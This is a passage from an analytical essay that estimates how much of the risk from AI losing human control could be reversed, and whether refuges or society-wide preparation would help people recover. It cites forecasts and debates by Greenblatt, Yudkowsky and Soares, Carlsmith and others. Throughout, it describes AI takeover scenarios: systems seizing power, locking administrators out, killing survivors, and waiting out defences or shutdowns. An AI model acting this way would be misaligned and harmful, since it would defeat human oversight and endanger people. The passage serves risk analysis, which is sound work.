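Greenblatt's 75% chance of avoiding extinction can't be used as a value for *a*, because he defines takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing "effectively all power", which leaves any survivors disempowered. In some of his scenarios, they live in a shelter that the AI maintains while it wrecks the rest of the planet. Nearly all of these takeovers are total losses of control, so *a* within them is close to zero.

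Most reversible losses fall outside Greenblatt's definition. They include a takeover attempt that fails, an AI system that seizes some infrastructure but can't hold it, and a group of interconnected automated systems that escapes human oversight without any of them planning to. Greenblatt mentions failed attempts only because they add to the deaths. He also considers an AI that has won most, but not all, of the power and might kill people because they still threaten it. People could still reverse that loss, though they might not have long to do so.

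A higher chance of survival can even come with a lower chance of recovery. Greenblatt expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of people, because they would otherwise struggle to secure power. But people are also most likely to defeat weaker systems. Suppose a weak system would kill half of humanity and the survivors would have a 50% chance of defeating it, while a strong system would kill nobody and couldn't be defeated. If the strong system escapes instead of the weak one, each person's chance of survival rises from 50% to 100%, but the chance of regaining control falls from 50% to zero.

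Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared advanced AI with precedents such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations, and found a similar gap between the chance of AI taking control and the chance of human extinction. Depending on how the precedents were combined, the mean chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 was 0.03% to 4%, while the mean chance that it controls the resources humans now hold was 16% to 26%. This supports Greenblatt's view that people could lose control without dying out. It provides little evidence about whether people could regain control, though the precedent of human intelligence is discouraging because no other species has taken control back from humans.

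### The view that nearly everyone dies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would wipe out humanity if it were built with anything like current techniques. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the book's website, they address the argument that sparing people would take very little of the AI's resources. Eight billion people at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts, which is trivial for something that can harvest stars. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI would still use the power for whatever it wanted most, just as most people don't give a little sugar to the nearest anthill.

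In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives another reason an AI might kill people. People who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real rival to the first, and the first may find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under that post that billions of deaths were more like 50% likely than 99%. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks an AI's preferences could easily be as messy. He also thinks mass death is more likely to come from wars between AI systems, or from a weak system that kills people because it can't win safely any other way. Soares accepted that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects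 it to then build an improved imitation of them. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, he and Yudkowsky write that they expect, "but only mostly", that superintelligence would just kill everyone.

This dispute matters less for *a* than for the death toll, because both sides are discussing what happens after an AI has won. If Christiano is right, more people would survive, but the AI would still be in control. Whether the AI would win matters more for *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares think the contest wouldn't be close, but a review in Lawfare lists this among the questions their book leaves open. Their thesis is also about superintelligence, so someone could accept all of it and still think *a* is well above zero if less capable systems are likely to escape control first.

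John Clark Levin (2026), in his *Shortform*, replied to Greenblatt that superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. He gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant is kept, as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. If there is a takeover, he puts the expected share of people killed at about 89%.

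That 89% depends on what he counts as a takeover. It matches the published numbers if takeovers are exactly the outcomes that kill more than 1% of people. If outcomes in the middle group kill half of all people on average, then (29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 89%. If 10 of the 63 percentage points for outcomes with fewer deaths were also takeovers, expected deaths in a takeover would fall to about 70%.

Levin's main argument is that people would fight back against an AI that was, for example, boiling the oceans, so either they would defeat it early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He adds that defences tend to hold and then fail all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and deaths suddenly jump. He also points out that fatal airliner crashes often kill everyone aboard and seldom kill about half. The comparison with crashes is weak, because passengers share one fuselage while humanity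 is spread over a planet. His argument about resistance is better. If it's right, it weakens the case for recovery preparedness, because people would usually reverse a loss of control early or not at all, and few catastrophes would leave a large population with years to rebuild.

### Forecasts that come close to measuring *a*

No published forecast or survey seems to estimate directly how much of the risk is a loss of control that could be reversed. Sienicki and Sienicki define a similar quantity, the chance of avoiding every permanent endpoint after an AI catastrophe, but they leave estimating it to further research. The sources below cover related questions.

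In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) divided the risk into six premises and gave each a probability. The fourth is that AI systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage, and the fifth is that some of this power-seeking scales up until it permanently disempowers all of humanity. Carlsmith gave the fifth a 40% chance if the first four hold. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. Their figure in May 2023 was 5%, according to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Power-seeking that causes this much damage would therefore stop short of permanent disempowerment 60% of the time by Carlsmith's estimate and 95% of the time by the superforecasters'.

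Those percentages are too high to use as *a* because they can include failures in which no one lost control. An AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage, about 1% of the world's yearly output, while its developers were still able to switch it off. If only a tenth to a half of the failures that stop short of permanent loss of control are real losses of control, Carlsmith's figure gives 6 to 30 reversible losses and 40 permanent ones out of every 100 failures. That puts *a* between 13% and 43%. Under the same assumption, the superforecasters' figure puts it between 66% and 90%.

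The superforecasters' numbers are also inconsistent. Multiplying their six answers gives a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, but their overall estimate was 1%. If the whole gap came from the fifth premise, their answer to it should have been about 24% instead of 5%, and *a* would be between 24% and 61%. Carlsmith warns that all such figures are subjective probabilities for loosely defined claims. The figures are also more than three years old.

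*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses categories closer to the ones needed here. It calls a loss of control *bounded* if people can contain it, perhaps at great cost, and *strict* if it is permanent. Its authors reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate economic damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded, and four ended in extinction. In one bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline.

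The 67% figure (eight out of 12) is a share of scenarios and doesn't account for how likely each one is. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate likelihoods, and they leave out scenarios in which people survive but are disempowered, which would add permanent cases. Their graph has separate axes for how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to stop, but they used the same damage estimate for both, so the second axis provides no independent evidence about reversibility.

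Denkenberger came closest to asking how much of the risk could be reversed. His *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), run on an effective altruism forum, included a catastrophe that kills about 10% of people without AI taking control, but he asked only whether people would call it doom, not how likely it was. He also notes that a survey of thousands of AI experts combined extinction and disempowerment in a single answer.

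Denkenberger's own estimates do put an upper limit on *a*. If artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) is built, he estimates a 15% chance of mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass loss of life. He finds it hard to imagine a vastly superior intelligence taking orders from humans in the long run, so most of the 60% is presumably permanent. Even if every mass-death case were reversible, *a* would be at most 15/75, or 20%. He has argued for years that resilience deserves more money, so he has no obvious reason to choose numbers that make reversible disasters look rare.

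| Source | Implied value of *a* | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Denkenberger's own estimates | At most 20% | Leaves out reversible losses with few deaths |
| Levin | At most 22% | Leaves out reversible losses that kill under 1% |
| Carlsmith | 13% to 43% | Depends on how many failures are losses of control |
| Superforecasters | 24% to 90% | Same, and their answers are inconsistent |
| Stix and colleagues | 67% | Counts scenarios, not probabilities |

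Levin's limit comes from treating his whole middle group as reversible, which is 8 of the 37 percentage points.

### A defensible range

A range of 10% to 80% covers most of these figures. Anyone who needs a single number could use 30%, which is near the middle on a logarithmic scale, but choosing it is a matter of judgement. Someone who expects the first uncontrolled system to be a superintelligence should use a figure below 10%.

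Much of the range comes from disagreement about slow handovers of power. Gruetzemacher lists gradual disempowerment among the losses that people could still reverse, at extreme cost. If half of Denkenberger's 60% were reversible, the maximum value of *a* would rise from 20% to 60%. But refuges and food stores would do little in those extra cases, so an analyst who includes those cases in *a* should use a much lower *r*, the added chance of recovery.

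The reversible share, *a*, also depends on when control is lost, since later systems will probably be harder to beat. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing control is 5% over the next three years, with 60% of that reversible, and another 15% after that, with only 10% reversible. Over the whole period, *a* is 4.5/20, or about 23%. Emergency food plans that are ready within months would be available for the early cases. A bunker that takes five years to build would be available only for later ones, so its *a* is 10%.

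A reversible loss of control may also come before a permanent one. Carlsmith's fifth premise is that some power-seeking scales up to permanent disempowerment, so a world that defeats three rogue systems and then loses control for good to a fourth still satisfies it. The first three recoveries delayed that loss and perhaps gave people a warning. Denkenberger thinks a failed takeover attempt could make people more cautious.

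### Whether resilience can make more losses reversible

So far we have treated *a* as fixed. Gruetzemacher argues that people can change it, because resilience can make some otherwise irreversible losses of control reversible, though at extreme cost. Building on security research at the RAND Corporation, he proposes relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence can't get around, so that nobody has to outsmart it. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from equipment that humans control.

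He also says that responses to a loss of control range from isolating a single system to shutting down a country's electricity supply, and that the most drastic would endanger billions of people by cutting off food, water and medicine. In his view, leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if people can survive it, and an AI system that expects a shutdown may decide that a takeover isn't worth attempting.

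If he's right, money spent on resilience partly raises *a* and partly works as prevention. The preventive effect could be as large as the direct benefit of recovery preparedness. The next table uses invented numbers: *p* is 10%, *a* is 30%, *s* is 50%, *r* is 5%, *g* is 0.8, and people would recover from 30% of reversible losses without any help.

| What the programme does | Calculation | Gain, in basis points |
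|---|---|---|
| Helps survivors recover | 10% × 30% × 50% × 5% × 0.8 | 6 |
| Makes another 2% of losses reversible | 10% × 2% × 30% × 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Deters 1% of losses | 10% × 1% × 0.93 | 9.3 |

*L*, the expected fraction of future value lost, is 0.93 after allowing for the unaided recoveries. In this case, a modest deterrent effect would be worth more than all the programme's help for survivors.

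Gruetzemacher gives no probabilities or costs, however, so his paper doesn't show what share of losses, if any, resilience would make reversible. The robot example assumes that systems which are secure today would also withstand a superintelligence, and much of the dispute is about whether they would. He would start with an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep control recoverable, but he isn't sure which organisation could compile it. He calls resilience politically tractable, but also says that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe.

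Gruetzemacher's claim about shutdowns is easier to believe. Suppose a government expects a shutdown to kill 10% of its people and fears that the AI might otherwise kill everyone. Counting only those lives, it should order the shutdown once it thinks the AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone. If food and water plans cut the shutdown's toll to 2%, that threshold also falls to 2%, which could let the government act in time. But a lower threshold also means more shutdowns over false alarms, each of which would still kill 2% of the population. The benefit also depends on somebody noticing and confirming the loss of control, and Gruetzemacher leaves both steps out of his framework.

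The shutdown would also have to last. He warns that an AI system could return as soon as people restored the networks, so a country might need to feed itself without them for much longer than the emergency.

Deterrence is the least certain of the three claims. Gruetzemacher himself notes that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take large risks, and Denkenberger makes the same point about models that companies soon retire. A more patient system might respond to good defences by waiting until it could defeat them. Deterrence would then mostly prevent the early, clumsy attempts that people could have reversed, so both *a* and the total risk would fall.

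Even if the second row of the table were right, the cost would matter. Prevention would gain 4.8 basis points for roughly $170 million, at the rate in the researcher model of AI safety and with the same *p*. Refitting the world's robots and power stations would almost certainly cost more. A donor could afford to develop the standards and lobby for them, but resilience would then raise *a* only if governments and manufacturers paid for the rest.

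## Whether refuges would survive and help people recover

If a loss of control is reversible, preparation still has to last through it (*s*) and then improve people's chances of recovering (*r*). Nobody seems to have published an estimate of either number for AI. The closest work is a debate about whether refuges would help in global catastrophes generally. Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the fullest sceptical case in a 2015 paper.

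### Beckstead's argument

According to Beckstead, a refuge makes a difference only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could have managed without them. He leaves aside how likely each catastrophe is and asks which ones would meet the other two conditions.

Some catastrophes are too destructive for refuges to help. He calls these *overkill* and includes runaway AI among them, because a very powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. Others, such as earthquakes and hurricanes, are *underkill*, because they leave so many people and so much equipment intact that recovery doesn't depend on a refuge. Refuges would also help little after lasting environmental damage, such as extreme climate change, because the people inside would come out to the same damaged world.

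He finds only two catastrophes in which the people in a refuge might be the sole survivors, and he doubts both. One is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon that would spread long-lasting radioactive fallout. As far as the public record shows, nobody has built one. The other is a pandemic engineered to kill everybody. Whoever released it would have to make a special effort to infect more than 100 peoples who live largely without outside contact.

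Refuges look more useful in a famine or a social collapse, but they are small compared with what would be left outside. Grain stores, livestock and shops would hold far more food than any refuge, so a refuge could help people survive a famine only by keeping its own supply from everyone else. After a collapse, Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive, or at least 800,000 people today. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested filling refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, but many people with those skills would be among the survivors anyway. A refuge might still have the only group with food, tools and skills in one place that was organised enough to use them. Beckstead thinks this possibility deserves more analysis.

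A new refuge also has to add to the protection that existing places provide. Switzerland has bunker space for more than its whole population, though with only four and a half months of food. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, typically with crews of over 100 who could stay underwater for more than 90 days. Such places are imperfect substitutes for a purpose-built refuge. For example, Mount Weather, an American government bunker, was at first all-male, which would have made repopulating the world difficult.

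He conjectures that money would probably do more good if it went to preventing pandemics and nuclear war, to building up the food, skills and equipment that survivors would need, or to testing how fast food production could grow in a crisis. He doesn't support this with a calculation.

### Better refuges, and islands

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015), in the same volume of *Futures*, is more hopeful. Baum and his colleagues argue that refuges could keep people alive through many catastrophes if they are designed well enough. Their ideal refuge would have *surface-independence*, meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface, and could be underground, underwater or in space. It would make its own food, perhaps by chemical synthesis, and people would live there all the time in case a catastrophe came without warning. It would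 also hold enough people to repopulate the world, along with seeds, tools and a library.

These features would mostly raise *s*. A better-sealed refuge is more likely to survive, but sealing it doesn't increase the outside world's need for it. Some features could even lower *r*. Baum and colleagues recommend secrecy to protect the refuge from desperate outsiders, but people who stay hidden can't teach anyone to farm or help restart a power station.

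Secrecy may not last, either. The American government built a secret bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia. A journalist exposed it in 1992, and it is no longer in use.

In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green challenge the claim that few catastrophes fall between underkill (some people would survive without a refuge) and overkill (even people in refuges would die). They point out that catastrophes quickly become rarer as they become more severe. If each step up in severity is ten times less likely than the one before, 90% of the catastrophes that unprepared people couldn't survive are only one step too severe for them, and people in a good refuge might survive those.

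This is a fair point about *s*, but the same steep decline means that few catastrophes are severe enough for anyone to need a refuge. The decline also fits natural disasters better than AI catastrophes. How many people an AI system kills depends on its goals and abilities, so there is no reason to expect most AI catastrophes to stop just beyond what unprepared people could survive.

One favoured site is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 residents and no airport. Survivors could probably feed themselves there for a very long time. But it has no large trees, so people who lost their ships might be unable to build new ones and never leave. In that case, they would keep the species alive without helping people elsewhere recover.

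Large islands could do more. Turchin and Green suggest that New Zealand, on its own, might keep technology at roughly a mid-twentieth-century level. They worry that survivors elsewhere would find it easier to loot the ruins than to make things, and would lose the skills to rebuild. A country that kept its universities and government could lead the reconstruction. This is probably the best reply to Beckstead, because such a country could provide the coordination he thinks refuges might add, on a much larger scale than a bunker could. However, preparing a country of several million people is closer to society-wide resilience than to building a refuge.

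The COVID-19 pandemic provides some evidence about refuges. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a case study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who found that China and Western Australia served as refuges for the first two years. China is not remote, so a refuge may not need to be geographically isolated. According to *No Place to Hide?*, islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. Places that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while other places had 167 excess deaths per 100,000.

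These results suggest that strict border controls can keep a disease out. But COVID-19 killed a small fraction of the people it infected, the outside world kept functioning, and nobody was trying to get the virus past the border. An AI system that released a pathogen during a takeover might try to get it into refuges.

### Which AI catastrophes a shelter helps with

The runaway AI that Beckstead counts as overkill is a total loss of control, which the factor *a* already excludes. *s* therefore depends on how a refuge would fare when the AI system is weaker, breaks down or eventually loses. Refuges do better in those cases, but underkill becomes the larger problem, because people are most likely to regain control when many of them are still alive and organised, and they would then have little need of a bunker.

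How much a shelter helps also depends on what is killing people.

| Cause of death | Does a shelter help? | What people face when they come out |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic during a takeover | Yes, if they are inside before the disease arrives | Possibly an AI system that is still active |
| A war during a takeover | Partly, against fallout and hunger more than direct attack | Whoever won the war |
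| Loss of power, food and water | Yes, but only for the few people inside | Probably many other survivors |
| Automated weapons that malfunction | Yes, in places the weapons can't reach | Weapons that have run out of fuel or ammunition |
| Industrial expansion by an AI system | Very little | A planet that may be uninhabitable |
| Deliberate killing of all survivors | Only while the AI system can't or doesn't bother to reach them | The same opponent |

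In Turchin and Green's scenario of malfunctioning weapons, a computer virus or a mistaken command makes a large army of drones attack people indiscriminately. People on remote islands without robots could wait until the drones stopped working. Because this AI catastrophe would end by itself, a refuge built for natural disasters might work well.

Refuges would help least against industrial expansion, which Greenblatt considers the largest source of extinction risk after a takeover. A refuge can't outlast the permanent destruction of the environment around it, and by that stage the AI system has already taken control. Refuges are therefore most useful against deaths that occur while control is still contested.

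### An opponent that can search and wait

An AI system, unlike an asteroid winter, might keep searching for survivors for as long as it exists, and it could learn from each failed search. It could also do nothing for decades and act only when people left their refuges.

Suppose a hostile system has a 5% chance of finding and destroying a particular refuge each year. The refuge then has a 60% chance of surviving ten years, but only an 8% chance of surviving fifty. If there is also a 5% chance each year that the system breaks down or people elsewhere defeat it, the refuge has about an even chance of outlasting the system. So *s* depends on how long the danger lasts as well as how strong the refuge is.

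Building more refuges also helps less against an opponent. If ten refuges each have a 10% chance of surviving, and their fates are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one survives. Independence could be roughly right for earthquakes or local disease outbreaks. But if an opponent that can defeat one refuge can defeat them all, the chance is still 10%.

Turchin and Green think a hostile AI system might decide that hunting down small, remote groups that pose no immediate threat is not worth the resources, though they add that this calculation could change over time. This could protect an isolated village, but it offers less protection to a refuge meant to help people regain control, because such a refuge is a threat if it has any chance of succeeding. A high *s* and a high *r* may therefore be hard to combine.

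### Why *r* is a difference

Even a refuge that survives may not change the outcome, because *r* is only the amount that preparation adds to *b*, the chance of recovery without preparation. So *r* is small if people would almost certainly recover anyway, or if recovery is very unlikely even with help.

As an example, take a programme that doubles the odds of recovery, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

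| Chance of recovery without the programme (*b*) | Chance with it | Added chance (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 percentage point |
| 50% | 67% | 17 percentage points |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 percentage points |

The same programme adds about seventeen times as much in the middle row as in the first. If a programme doubles the odds, *r* is largest when *b* is 41%, and real programmes should show a similar pattern even if they don't exactly double the odds. "Doubles the chance of recovery" is therefore of little use to a donor who doesn't know the original chance.

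Recovery also depends on whether the AI system is still running. If it has stopped working, perhaps because the power stations and data centres it relied on are gone, survivors mainly have to stay alive and rebuild. If it is still running, they also have to defeat it or shut it down. Nearly all the evidence on unaided recovery is about rebuilding.

### How well people might recover without help

In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She thought extinction was very unlikely even if a catastrophe killed 90% of people, badly damaged infrastructure and changed the climate. If 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 survivors, she still thought it fairly unlikely. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

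Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. Repopulating the world might take only 100 to 1,000 people, so a single surviving group could be enough.

That calculation assumes that each group survives or dies independently of the others, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If the same number of people were instead split into 80 groups of 100,000, the chance of extinction would be 45%. A drought may ruin one region but not another, whereas an AI system could attack every region at once. Her optimism therefore applies to an AI catastrophe only if the AI system has stopped or can't reach most of the survivors.

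Avoiding extinction is also a very low standard. In her mildest case, half the world's population dies and infrastructure is undamaged. She thinks civilisation would probably not collapse, but if it did collapse, she expects only tens of millions of the remaining 4 billion people to survive in the long run. Preparation could save billions of lives after such a collapse while hardly changing the chance of extinction.

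In a second analysis, a rough draft from 2019 and 2020 that she published in 2022, Rodriguez put the odds that survivors would regain modern technology at between 97% and 99.99%. Her best guess was that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000 years. If these odds are right and the AI system is gone, preparation can raise the chance of long-run recovery by at most 3 percentage points, and possibly by as little as 0.01.

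Her odds come from a race between recovery and extinction. If recovery takes *T* years on average, and extinction would take *E* years on average, her figures match the formula

**chance of recovering first = E / (E + T)**

She takes *E* to be 870,000 years, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived natural dangers. With *T* at 30,000 years, near the top of her pessimistic range, the chance is 97%. With a much more cautious *E* of 14,000 years, it falls to 32%.

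By this formula, preparation adds much more to the chance of recovery when survivors face an active opponent. Suppose preparation halves the time to recovery from 1,000 years to 500. With only natural dangers, this raises the chance of recovery from 99.89% to 99.94%, so *r* is 0.06 percentage points. If a surviving AI system has a 1% chance of wiping people out each year, *E* is about 100 years. The same preparation then raises the chance of recovery from 9% to 17%, so *r* is nearly 8 percentage points. The gain is larger because survivors have much less time in which to recover.

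The recovery times are less certain than the odds imply. Rodriguez expects recovery to be 3 to 90 times as fast as the original path to industry, because survivors would inherit tools, books and institutions. Most of that speed-up comes from a factor of 5 to 10 for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without that factor, the range is about 0.5 to 9, so recovery could be slower than the first time. She warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote it, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder.

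Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, gets a similar order of magnitude from archaeology and history. He estimates that going from hunting and gathering to industry would take roughly 5,000 years under favourable conditions, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. That includes about 2,000 years to reach early farming, 2,500 more to reach a complex pre-industrial society, and another 500 to industrialise. He is much less sure that survivors would complete every step, since industrialisation arguably began only once and much of the easily accessible coal has already been used.

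Recoveries from past population losses are mildly encouraging. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe's population recovered in about two centuries. Jehn also reports a study by Riris and colleagues, who used radiocarbon dates to track populations over the past 30,000 years. Most downturns took 100 to 500 years to recover from, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Societies that had suffered more downturns recovered faster, so the modern world, which has little experience of them, may recover more slowly.

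None of these cases came close to a global collapse or involved an opponent more capable than the survivors. Most people in these societies also already knew how to grow or find food. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, considers extinction and permanent collapse unlikely but doesn't rule either out.

Rodriguez's draft also gives a reason to doubt the value of storing more books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, including some 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, so many books should survive without a special vault. Practical skills are easier to lose, because people learn much of medicine and engineering by working with someone experienced. Training people may therefore add more to *r* than storing textbooks.

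### Refuges and society-wide preparation compared

A sealed bunker is probably more likely to survive than a national food plan. Stores and power stations are exposed, and an AI system might sabotage any part of a plan that relies on computer networks. But a bunker tends to survive completely or not at all, while a country can lose half its emergency stores and still use the rest. *No Place to Hide?* gives examples of resilience that don't depend on hiding: regions that use few industrial inputs should keep growing about as much food after losing infrastructure, and older electricity grids can return to manual control, as Ukraine's did.

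Society-wide preparation has a much clearer advantage on *r*. People trying to shut down an AI system need engineers, soldiers and officials who have enough food and water to keep working. A refuge for a few hundred people can't supply them all. A refuge matters most when nearly everyone outside has died, or when the survivors lack a skill that only its crew has. For AI, that skill might be restarting essential services without computers that the AI system could have tampered with. This is a better reason for a specialised crew than Hanson's farmers, because far fewer people would already know how to do it. But training such people in many towns may work as well as keeping them underground.

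The next table combines these points using invented numbers. Each row gives a kind of reversible loss, its share of all such losses, and the values of *s* and *r* for both kinds of preparation.

| Reversible loss of control | Share | Refuge | Society-wide preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people survive and must shut down an active AI system | 70% | *s* 90%, *r* 0.1% | *s* 60%, *r* 5% |
| Most people die and the AI system stops working | 20% | *s* 70%, *r* 1% | *s* 50%, *r* 1% |
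| Most people die and the AI system stays active for years | 10% | *s* 20%, *r* 5% | *s* 10%, *r* 2% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives *s·r* of about 0.3% for the refuge and 2.2% for society-wide preparation, before accounting for cost. Society-wide preparation is about seven times as effective, almost entirely because of the first row. If the scenario in that row never happened and the other two kept their relative shares, the refuge would be twice as effective as society-wide preparation.

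The table also shows why an analyst shouldn't average *s* and *r* separately. The refuge's *s* averages 79%, and its *r* averages 0.77% across all losses. Multiplying these gives 0.6%, twice the correct answer, because the refuge survives most reliably in the cases where it adds least. The right *r* is the average over only the cases in which the refuge survives, which is about 0.4%.

For a refuge, reasonable ranges seem to be 30% to 80% for *s* and 0.1% to 2% for *r*. For society-wide preparation, they seem to be 30% to 70% for *s* and 1% to 10% for *r*. These ranges are judgements without direct evidence from AI catastrophes, and they assume that the refuge is still funded and crewed when people need it. The higher values of *r* for a refuge suit someone who expects a reversible loss of control to kill nearly everyone, while a value close to zero suits someone who expects people to regain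 control within weeks.

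## The value of recovery compared with the value of avoiding extinction

People who agree about the odds of recovery can still disagree about what recovery is worth. The factor *g* is the value gained when survivors regain control, and *L* is the value lost when people lose control. Both are fractions of the value of a future in which people never lose control of AI, and both depend on whose lives count and what makes a future good.

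### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war. He believed the difference between the two wars is far greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

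If the population stayed at 8 billion and each person lived for 80 years, 10¹⁷ people would live over a billion years, about 12 million times today's population. Matthew Rendall quotes a similar estimate, that a war that killed everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than one that left survivors.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the happiness lost if future people never existed. Others care little about the sum of happiness but a lot about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would expect the highest achievements to come in later centuries. The argument therefore doesn't depend on utilitarianism, but it assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would rebuild.

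The cost-effectiveness of a refuge depends greatly on whether one counts future generations. A $2 billion bunker with a crew of 200 and a 0.1% chance of being the one thing that saves humanity from extinction would save 0.2 present lives in expectation, at $10 billion each. If humanity then lasted a billion years, or 40 million generations of 25 years, the bunker would also add 40,000 generations in expectation, at $50,000 each. Beckstead quotes Jason Matheny, an advocate of refuges, who accepts that 100 survivors would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth but calls this a small setback compared with extinction.

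Schubert, Caviola and Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They found that people want to prevent extinction but that, as Parfit believed, most don't consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly causes it.

### Permanent harm short of extinction

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), where Seth Baum works, disputes the idea that extinction belongs in a category of its own. A catastrophe with survivors also does permanent damage, unless civilisation recovers so completely that it returns to its previous path. Baum and colleagues call permanent harm to civilisation "a similarly immense loss".

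GCRI is right to put a permanently worse civilisation in the same category as extinction, but the two losses can differ a lot in size. If a rebuilt civilisation were 10% worse forever, the loss would be a tenth of the loss from extinction. Over a billion years, that would still be far greater than the loss from the deaths in the catastrophe itself. Delay matters much less, because even 3,700 years of rebuilding, the top of Rodriguez's best-guess range, is only 0.0004% of a billion years.

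Permanent harm weakens the case for recovery spending more than it strengthens the case for prevention. Suppose 30% of losses of control are reversible and people would recover unaided from 30% of the reversible ones. L is then 0.91 if a recovered civilisation is as good as an uninterrupted one. If a recovered civilisation is worth only 0.8 times as much, L rises by 2%, to 0.93, while g falls by 20%.

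However, preparation could also make the recovered civilisation better, which the product a·s·r·g leaves out. Rodriguez's lowest estimate of the chance of unaided recovery is 97%, so preparation could raise that chance by at most three percentage points. Making the rebuilt civilisation 5% better would be worth as much as raising it by nearly five. For catastrophes that people would probably recover from, working on the quality of the recovery may therefore make more sense than working on its likelihood.

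### Survival under an AI's rule

Survival may preserve very little of what Parfit wanted to protect after a lasting AI takeover, because the AI system controls what happens to the world. People who survive an asteroid impact have no such rival, so their descendants can do what they like with the world.

This is clearest on the *total view*, which holds that every additional good life makes the world better. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that, on this view, nearly all the expected value or disvalue of humanity's future comes from scenarios in which people or their descendants settle space, because far more of them could live there. If an AI system confined people to Earth, they would lose almost all of that value, however comfortably they lived.

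Greenblatt thought AI systems might spare humanity because doing so would use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, people living on that share would keep less than a billionth of the possible value. On that assumption, a refuge that led to permanent disempowerment instead of extinction would save the people inside but preserve almost none of the possible value.

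On other views, survival is worth more. Someone who values art and science might think that a people left in peace for a billion years had a worthwhile future, though it is hard to call a world just when its inhabitants have no say in it. An older version of this question appears in the Cold War debate about whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan (1986) thought the debate greatly oversimplified matters, since no policy decision was a straight choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war. The parallel with AI is also limited, because one reason to prefer domination by other people is that regimes fall, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. If people could expect an AI system's rule to end like that, the loss of control would be reversible, and the factor *a* already covers those cases.

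To include the value of an unrecovered world, call it *v*, and let *h* be the value of a recovered one. Then

**g = h − v**

**L = 1 − v − a·b·(h − v)**

where *b* is again the chance of recovery without preparation. If a recovered world is as good as an uninterrupted one (h = 1), a higher v shrinks g and L by the same proportion, and the comparison between prevention and recovery doesn't change. If h is 0.8, raising v from 0 to 0.4 halves g, from 0.8 to 0.4, but lowers L only from 0.93 to 0.56. Recovery spending then becomes about 18% less attractive relative to prevention.

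People who think an AI civilisation could have value of its own, even without humans, can use the same formula with a higher v. Someone who expects the AI system to create a great deal of suffering can use a negative v, which makes both kinds of spending more valuable.

### What kind of civilisation would recover

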